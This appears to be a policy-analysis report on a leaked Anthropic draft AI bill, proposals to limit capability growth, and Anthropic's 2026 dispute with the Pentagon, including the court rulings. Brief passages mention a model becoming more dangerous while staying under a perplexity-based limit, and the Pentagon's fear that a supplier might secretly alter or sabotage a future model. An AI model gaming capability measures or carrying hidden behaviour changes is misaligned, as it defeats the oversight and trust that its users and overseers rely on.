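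The Commerce Department can easily meet most of the tests. The danger involves a biological weapon, an outbreak could kill far more than 50 people, and the evaluator's work shows that the harm is foreseeable. But nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. If a judge takes "imminent" to mean that a particular attack is close, the department has to wait for evidence of an attacker. It can act before release only if the judge accepts that the danger becomes imminent once the public can use the model.

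The department then has to prepare its own case. If that takes a week and the judge takes ten days, the order comes on day 20, six days after the release. The order can still end public access to a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but if the developer has let people download the model, they may keep their copies.

If the developer fixed the weakness with a better safeguard on day 5, the department would have a much weaker case and the public would lose nothing from a release. This is a good reason to let a court hear the developer's side, but the hearing can come after a temporary order.

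### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected most to the lack of licensing. He expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a bill that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

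Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. SB 53 contains no power to block a model, so the states would mainly have lost their general legal powers and the chance to pass stronger laws, which Hashim thought were already on the way.

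Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces it with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what its framework would look like as a bill. The text left out some of the company's newer ideas because staff were still working out whether they could turn those ideas into law.

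Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft already preserved whistleblower laws and liability under state common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

Cimino was less willing to compromise on blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, as they do for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law is quicker than this comparison suggests, because the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. In the example above, such an order could stop the release on day 10. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the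 power.

Cimino defended the thresholds as coming from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. The numbers did come from that law, but he did not address their new role. He also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If so, officials could still have used export controls to take models offline, as they did with Anthropic's own models in June. That is hard to reconcile with a clause barring other agencies from suspending a model, unless a judge decided that an export control did not count as a suspension.

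Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought fear of the government had shaped the draft. Hashim called it the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and now trying to protect itself. If he is right, Anthropic's lobbying and the government's hostility influenced each other. The company had good reason to be afraid, but the framework already included a rule that officials must treat all developers alike. That rule would protect Anthropic from a grudge without making it harder to block a reckless competitor's model.

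### Amodei's account

On 7 December Amodei published a long post about his part in AI legislation. Bullock had prompted it by writing that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and that it was time to judge the company by its actions. The fullest report of the post is *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

Amodei wrote that he had not read the leaked draft because it was not a major effort to pass a real bill. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. He took responsibility for two mistakes: his staff had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and its language on overriding state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic's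 position on regulation had not changed.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic's chief executive had read the draft. His claim that it was a minor exercise fits Cimino's explanation that congressional offices had asked to see the framework in bill form. It fits less well with the company's response to the leak. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the company as calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Legislators who received the draft had no reason to assume that the chief executive had never seen it. They could also have treated it as the most that the industry's strongest supporter of regulation would ask for.

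In the post, Amodei also said he had personally written several possible structures for an alternative to SB 1047, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral.

He wrote that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed the company had played a key part in the Illinois law. The White House helped to defeat a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah. If Anthropic promoted that bill, the White House's opposition is weaker evidence that the administration opposed safety laws regardless of who backed them.

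Critics online asked why Amodei, the head of a private company, should be designing American law. Some accused him of trying to suppress open models that competed with Anthropic's. Amodei said he would lobby in person in the states and in Washington over the coming months.

### Limits on how fast AI improves

By the time the draft leaked, Amodei was publicly asking for much more. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Cimino described these ideas as too new for the draft.

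In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation built on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
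- Governments and companies would control the overall pace of progress.

He opposed a complete pause, partly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

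They needed a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would set a minimum perplexity that models could not go below until their developer had satisfied the safety condition.

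Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so the model could become more dangerous without reaching the limit.

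Kaplan objects to how the limit would be measured, and the two companies seem closer on the principle of having one. A limit on capability would also avoid the main weakness of the leaked draft, because the government would not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Instead, the developer of the virus-designing model would have to show that its safeguards worked before going past the limit. But OpenAI was proposing an agreement between developers, and without a law to enforce it, a company could leave if it expected to gain by doing so.

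### How Washington received the companies

By October, many people in government were tired of hearing from AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers saw the executives as a serious political liability. Even officials who favoured AI wished its leaders would talk less about catastrophe and get on with building safe products. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to convince the public of AI's value.

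In early October, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary" and accusing him of an alarmist approach to AI ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Sacks had made a similar complaint about fear-mongering a year earlier.

Democrats had different objections. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, criticised executives such as Altman for suggesting that the world should accept some harm in return for AI's benefits. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its closeness to Trump. No public message would have satisfied both Khanna, who thought AI leaders were too relaxed about the dangers, and Moreno, who thought they were frightening people too much.

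Administration officials also faulted Anthropic because Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic responded that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews.

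The draft bill leaked a week later and made the company look inconsistent as well. Officials had heard Anthropic oppose federal preemption, then read that its own bill included it. The clause alone did not contradict Anthropic's position, but the draft fell well short of the federal rules the company had set as a condition for preemption. Cimino's partial retreat deepened the distrust.

OpenAI also drew criticism. Alex Bores, whose defeat Brockman had helped to fund, called the company's policy proposals vague and said it ultimately wanted to block state regulation. The complaints about alarming talk and confusing lobbying covered both companies, so they aren't evidence of a particular grudge against Anthropic. The anger over the late disclosure was directed only at Anthropic, but officials could have felt it whatever they thought of the company's safety bills.

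## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and how far lobbying explains it

In February 2026, eight months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Trump barred the company from federal work. The ban followed an argument over two terms in a Pentagon contract, and neither post announcing it mentions AI legislation. But Amodei told his staff that the company's support for regulation was one of the real reasons.

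Emails and sworn statements from the dispute became public after Anthropic sued. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled for Anthropic, so her choice of quotations may favour the company, but she reproduces both posts in full.

### The $200 million agreement and the demand for "all lawful uses"

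American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always included the restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions, because it could not see what military users asked Claude and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

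In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing laws. A promise to obey the law would not have answered that objection, because Anthropic thought the law allowed too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to switch.

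Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth thought a supplier should not set such limits. On 9 January 2026 he ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A military commander would understandably object to that.

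Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

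Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### What each measure prohibited

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. It cited a law that Congress passed after becoming concerned in 2010 about sabotage of military computer systems. The Pentagon also designated the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

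| Measure | What it prohibited |
|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's technology by a federal agency, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | "Any commercial activity" with Anthropic by any company that does business with the military |
| Formal designation, 3 March | Supply by Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems |
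| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | Use of Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon's sensitive systems |
| Pentagon technology chief's memo, 5 March | Anthropic products on any Pentagon system after 180 days, with matching restrictions in contractors' contracts |

Hegseth's post went much further than the designation it announced. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia, which works with the military and sells Anthropic the chips it depends on. Taken literally, the post would have forced Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic those chips. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) pointed out that the formal letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

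More than a hundred business customers still reacted to the posts by telling Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the ban. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no weapons, announced that it was also dropping Anthropic's products. A dispute over military contract terms does not readily explain a ban that broad.

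### Michael's memorandum

The government's record contains only one detailed explanation of the sanctions, Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote it three days after the posts, so it cannot show what Trump and Hegseth had considered beforehand. It supported the formal designation that Hegseth signed on 3 March.

The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach an installed model and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. In court the government stopped defending the claim about installed models and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model. Any AI supplier could do that, and the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. The argument therefore depended on whether officials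 could trust the company.

Michael gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role" in operational decisions. He accused it of using the talks for publicity and acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

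His evidence for the last complaint was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use. The emails show that Michael and Amodei were already arguing about the contract in December, before the American attacks on Venezuela. This contradicts a report, repeated in Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*, that the feud began when it emerged that Claude had been used in those attacks.

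None of the reasons the court quotes from the memorandum concerns lobbying, election spending or safety legislation. Michael didn't need to mention those subjects, and a careful official would have left them out. But he cited Anthropic's statements to the press, which were just as risky to include in a document that a court might read.

### The contract terms as the cause

Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses best explains why the Pentagon no longer wanted Claude. Hegseth had ordered a clause allowing all lawful uses for every AI supplier. Government lawyers also point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and faced no sanctions until it refused the clause. Their argument counts against both lobbying and public criticism as the cause.

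The Pentagon developed its case in an appeal brief in May, arguing that AI models are opaque and change quickly, so a breakdown of trust with the company that makes them is itself a security problem (Whitford, 2026, *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*). This is a serious point, because a buyer cannot inspect a model the way it can inspect a truck, and may reasonably avoid a supplier that disapproves of the buyer's plans.

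But a buyer in that position can buy from another company. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude's performance. Hegseth's threats of 24 February are also hard to reconcile, because a supply chain risk designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that the Pentagon needs it.

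Hegseth may have been bargaining. If he mainly wanted the clause, he had reason to threaten whatever would hurt Anthropic most, even if the threats were inconsistent with each other. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The email suggests Michael, at least, still expected a deal and did not see Anthropic as a saboteur.

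Yet the sanctions were badly designed as a bargaining tactic. Trump announced them more than an hour before the deadline, and said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Hegseth called his decision "final". A company has less reason to make concessions if it expects the punishment to continue whatever it does.

### Public criticism during the talks

Anthropic's public criticism explains the severity of the sanctions better than its contract terms do. Hegseth opened his post by accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason why an ordinary business dispute had become a security threat.

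The timing offers some support. The government's record does not mention a supply chain risk until after the press reported on the talks. Hegseth first raised the designation on 24 February, and the posts appeared the day after Amodei's public refusal.

But Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the contract and criticised the Pentagon's demand, so the one-day gap fits either explanation. The statement cannot have caused the threat Hegseth made two days earlier. If public criticism prompted that threat, it must have been the January essay, the New York Times interview or the earlier press reports.

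Hegseth's post also mixed complaints about rhetoric with an objection to the contract terms, since he wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations. The government says it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. According to Hegseth, the other suppliers had never raised the issue, so there is no close comparison to test this claim. Lin rejected the government's argument in August 2026, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September.

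### Older resentment, and Amodei's memo

The administration had disliked Anthropic for reasons largely unrelated to the Pentagon. Before the 2024 election, Amodei urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris and described Trump as a "feudal warlord". Anthropic later hired several former Biden officials. Amodei criticised Trump's policy on chip exports, and the company and the administration disagreed over how Anthropic's limits on surveillance affected agencies such as the FBI. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to Sacks had examined whether Claude was "woke". In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, and in December Amodei met officials and senators to try to improve relations.

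Support for AI regulation was therefore one grievance among many. Amodei named it as one in a memo to staff on 27 February, hours after the sanctions. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic began with its failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise". He then listed its support for regulation, "which is against their agenda", its honesty about subjects such as job losses, and its refusal to give up its red lines.

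The memo shows what Amodei told his employees, but it is weaker evidence of why officials acted. He had spent months negotiating with the Pentagon, so his impression deserves some weight, but in the passages quoted in the press he does not cite any official who told him that regulation was a reason. He was also writing to employees on a day when they needed to hear that the company had behaved well.

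Amodei partly disowned the memo after The Information, a technology news site, published it on 4 March. According to Fortune (2026), he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not specifically say he had been wrong about regulation. In an apparent reply, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

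The memo did not cause the designation, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the memo leaked. The memo may have damaged the negotiations. The emails between Michael and Amodei in the court record stop on 4 March, though Anthropic also received the designation letter that day.

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic is the best evidence against lobbying as the main cause of the break. In June, Amodei had published his essay against the moratorium, one of the White House's main AI policies, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on 1 July. The Pentagon still made the agreement that month, and the General Services Administration made its own in August, so opposing the policy had not made Anthropic unacceptable as a supplier.

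This evidence has limits. The officials who chose suppliers may have paid little attention to the moratorium. Sacks had already criticised Anthropic on his podcast, but he did not accuse it of regulatory capture until October. Anthropic also did more to annoy him after the July award, endorsing SB 53 in September and announcing its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, 15 days before the sanctions. But Amodei gave his interview about surveillance and autonomous weapons that same day, so we cannot tell from the date whether the gift or the interview angered officials, if either did.

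The language of the posts is stronger evidence of general political hostility. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth mentioned "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. These phrases suggest that both men saw the company as a political opponent, but they don't show that either was thinking about safety laws. Both posts directly attacked Anthropic's terms of service.

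### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It promised safeguards, including a "safety layer", but the contract allowed "all lawful use". TechRadar notes that this wording leaves a grey area, because the law may permit some domestic surveillance. In his memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" meant to placate OpenAI's employees.

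OpenAI's leaders also had closer financial ties to Trump. Altman gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, in addition to their gifts to Leading the Future.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety legislation | Had opposed the moratorium | Had also endorsed SB 53 and funded Public First Action | Had not endorsed SB 53, but supported New York's final law |
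| Contract terms | Kept both usage restrictions | Refused to drop them | Accepted "all lawful use", with some safeguards |
| Public dispute with the Pentagon | None known | Yes | None known |
| Ties to Trump | Amodei had supported Harris | No donations to Trump, according to Amodei | Large donations by its leaders |
| Result | Agreement worth up to $200 million | Barred from federal work | New agreement |

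In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic differed on everything that might explain why the Pentagon treated them differently, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. It is also uncertain how much the contracts differed in practice. If OpenAI's safeguards prevented the uses that Anthropic had refused, politics would look more important, because the Pentagon would have accepted limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for seeking. If the safeguards did little, the contract terms would explain the different treatment well.

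A more useful comparison is between Anthropic in February 2026 and Anthropic seven months earlier. Its leaders, its politics and the two restrictions were much the same. In between, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the argument had become public. Anthropic's lobbying had also grown, so the comparison does not rule out lobbying as a cause, but the dispute with the Pentagon was the larger change.

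Supporting a strict state bill was evidently not enough to exclude a supplier. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, which was stricter than any bill Anthropic had endorsed by February 2026, yet in January 2026 Hegseth announced that the military would use the Grok models made by Musk's company, xAI. The comparison is only a partial test, because Musk had helped to pay for Trump's 2024 campaign, and that may have mattered much more to the administration than his opinion of a California bill.

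### The talks over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems against attack. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access to the model. On 17 April Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic described in court as "productive and constructive". The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun using it, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary had told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

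Anthropic did not reduce its political activity in return. It spent more on federal lobbying from April to June than in the previous three months, and in July it gave Public First Action another $20 million. If officials had cut the company off mainly because of its lobbying, they would have had more reason to avoid it in the spring than in February.

The talks do not prove that lobbying played no part in the original decision. Officials may have disliked Anthropic as much as before but needed a model that could find weaknesses in important software. The White House and the intelligence agencies may also have disagreed with Hegseth. Lin had also temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March, so civilian agencies no longer had to follow Trump's order. The talks are better evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

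### How much lobbying explains

Anthropic probably started the break by refusing the contract clause, and its public criticism probably made the punishment much harsher. Political dislike may partly explain why Trump extended a Pentagon dispute to the whole government. Lobbying for safety laws contributed to that dislike, but it was probably a minor cause of the sanctions. The lobbying had not prevented the 2025 agreements, and the only document that lists it as a reason came from Amodei.

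There is little evidence of why Trump himself acted. The government's record contains his post but no analysis written before it, so Michael's later memorandum is weak evidence of his reasons. Messages between the White House and the Pentagon in February could change this assessment. Lobbying would look like a direct cause if officials discussed SB 53 or the gift to Public First Action while choosing the sanctions, but Amodei's list would look mostly mistaken if they discussed only the contract and the press coverage.

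### Relations from September to December 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented publicly on Anthropic in early September. Michael responded the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. That month, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a military data system run by Palantir.

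Trump's attitude is harder to describe. He attacked Amodei in a Truth Social post in September, calling him a "perfect little angel", but Amodei also attended Trump's meeting with AI executives that month. The appeals court left the Pentagon's designation in place on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic made its stock-market filing, Form S-1, public on 26 October. Without naming Trump, the company says in the filing that its positions, values, policy advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic also warned that officials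 might act against it but not against similar competitors.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic treats the Pentagon dispute as a continuing commercial problem. It warns that the case could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against buying, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says the Commerce Department could bring back its export controls.

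The company listed its policy advocacy alongside its values and its executives' remarks, and did not say which had done the most damage. It had no reason to separate them for investors, who would lose money whichever was responsible.

Anthropic told investors it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy, and Amodei's promise in December to lobby in person suggests it will.

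## What the courts decided about the Pentagon's sanctions

Anthropic challenged the sanctions in two courts on 9 March 2026, and the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. In September, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both rulings can be in effect at the same time because they concern different measures.

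### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A company can challenge a designation under the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in a federal trial court. Anthropic's case there also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives a supplier 60 days to petition that court and bars every other court from reviewing the decision. So Lin, the trial judge, could not cancel the second designation even if she thought the Pentagon had no good reason to distrust Anthropic.

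The two laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings the Pentagon must make | The exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
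| Warning the supplier first | Not in the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where a supplier sues | District court | D.C. Circuit |

A supplier that openly limits its product fits the second definition more easily than the first. It is certainly a "person" and arguably manipulates the product, but few people would call it an adversary intent on subversion. The D.C. Circuit could therefore uphold the second designation without contradicting Lin's reading of the first statute. Their disagreement about the First Amendment is harder to reconcile, because the Constitution is the same whichever statute the Pentagon uses.

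### The first rulings, in March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the § 3252 designation and both posts until she could decide the case. In *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she pointed out that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. She doubted that measures this broad had much to do with the government's stated security concerns. Under the injunction, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary means.

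The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges agreed to decide the case quickly.

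Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That was an exaggeration, since the order settled only what would happen while the case continued. The two courts also faced different requests. Lin suspended orders that reached every federal agency and every military contractor, while Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to interfere in the Pentagon's own choice of suppliers.

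### What Anthropic had to prove

Lin's final judgment of 27 August runs to 59 pages. She decided the case without a trial, because the two sides did not genuinely dispute the facts that mattered. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a company that alleges retaliation must prove three things:

- It engaged in protected activity.
- The government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
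- The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

For the first element, Lin relied on what Anthropic had told officials and the public about its two limits on military use, not on its support for AI regulation. Government lawyers argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation gets no protection. Lin answered with two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), a case about public-sector unions, the Court treated bargaining over state employees' benefits as a matter of great public concern. What the military may do with AI is surely as much a matter of public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court rejected the idea that officials can escape a First Amendment claim by targeting a group's business relationships.

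The government did not contest the second element. Lin cited Anthropic's expected losses and fear in the rest of the industry. A group of 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the sanctions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared the same treatment.

Motive was harder to prove. Lin relied on the timing of the sanctions and the language of the posts and Michael's memorandum, in which he complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. Both posts accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private emails were courteous and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. She also saw no reason for officials to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, unless they wanted to make an example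 of the company.

Her reading of "strong-arm" is open to doubt. Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to force the military to obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Michael's memorandum, with its complaints about the press, is better evidence for her conclusion.

### Would refusing the contract have been enough?

Once a company has proved all three elements, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate. Showing that it *could* have done so is not enough. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the government loses.

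Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. They also argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements.

Lin rejected this partly because the government had filed another document in which the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract's terms. Lin reasoned that, given this fear, signing would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions, so its refusal to sign could not explain them.

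She also thought the history of the relationship counted against the government. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years before anyone at the Pentagon called them a security risk. Government lawyers cited one of Michael's emails to show that trust had broken down during the talks, but in that email Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon rather than questioning whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

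Lin believed that officials were following two separate courses as negotiations continued. Michael was working towards a deal by email while Hegseth threatened Anthropic and then announced its punishment. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was willing to sign a contract after punishing the company, it had not punished the company for its position on the contract.

Lin's argument from the government's filing is the weakest of these. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. But the ultimatum also weakens the government's case, because signing a contract would not have made Anthropic safe if it was likely to sabotage its models. The threat makes more sense as a bargaining tactic than as a punishment for speech or a precaution against sabotage.

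### Pickering balancing

The government also asked for a more lenient test, Pickering balancing, named after *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision about a schoolteacher. The government has to run its offices and schools efficiently, so it may limit its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional if applied to the general public. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this reasoning to independent contractors.

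Under this test, a contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the government's action. The government can still win by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak, or that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin held that the test did not apply. In the earlier cases, the government had made decisions that any customer might make, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. Here it had barred Anthropic from working for any agency and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer conceded that the test covers only decisions to keep or end a contract (Parloff 2026, live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Lin added that officials who make a public example of one company are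 acting as regulators rather than customers, because they are trying to influence all the other companies.

She applied the test anyway and reached the same result. She found that Anthropic had addressed a matter of public concern, because the discussion went beyond one contract to the proper limits on government use of AI. The government's interest in national security was legitimate, but nobody had explained why it required a ban at agencies with no role in national security. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe the danger was real, most recently in the talks over Mythos.

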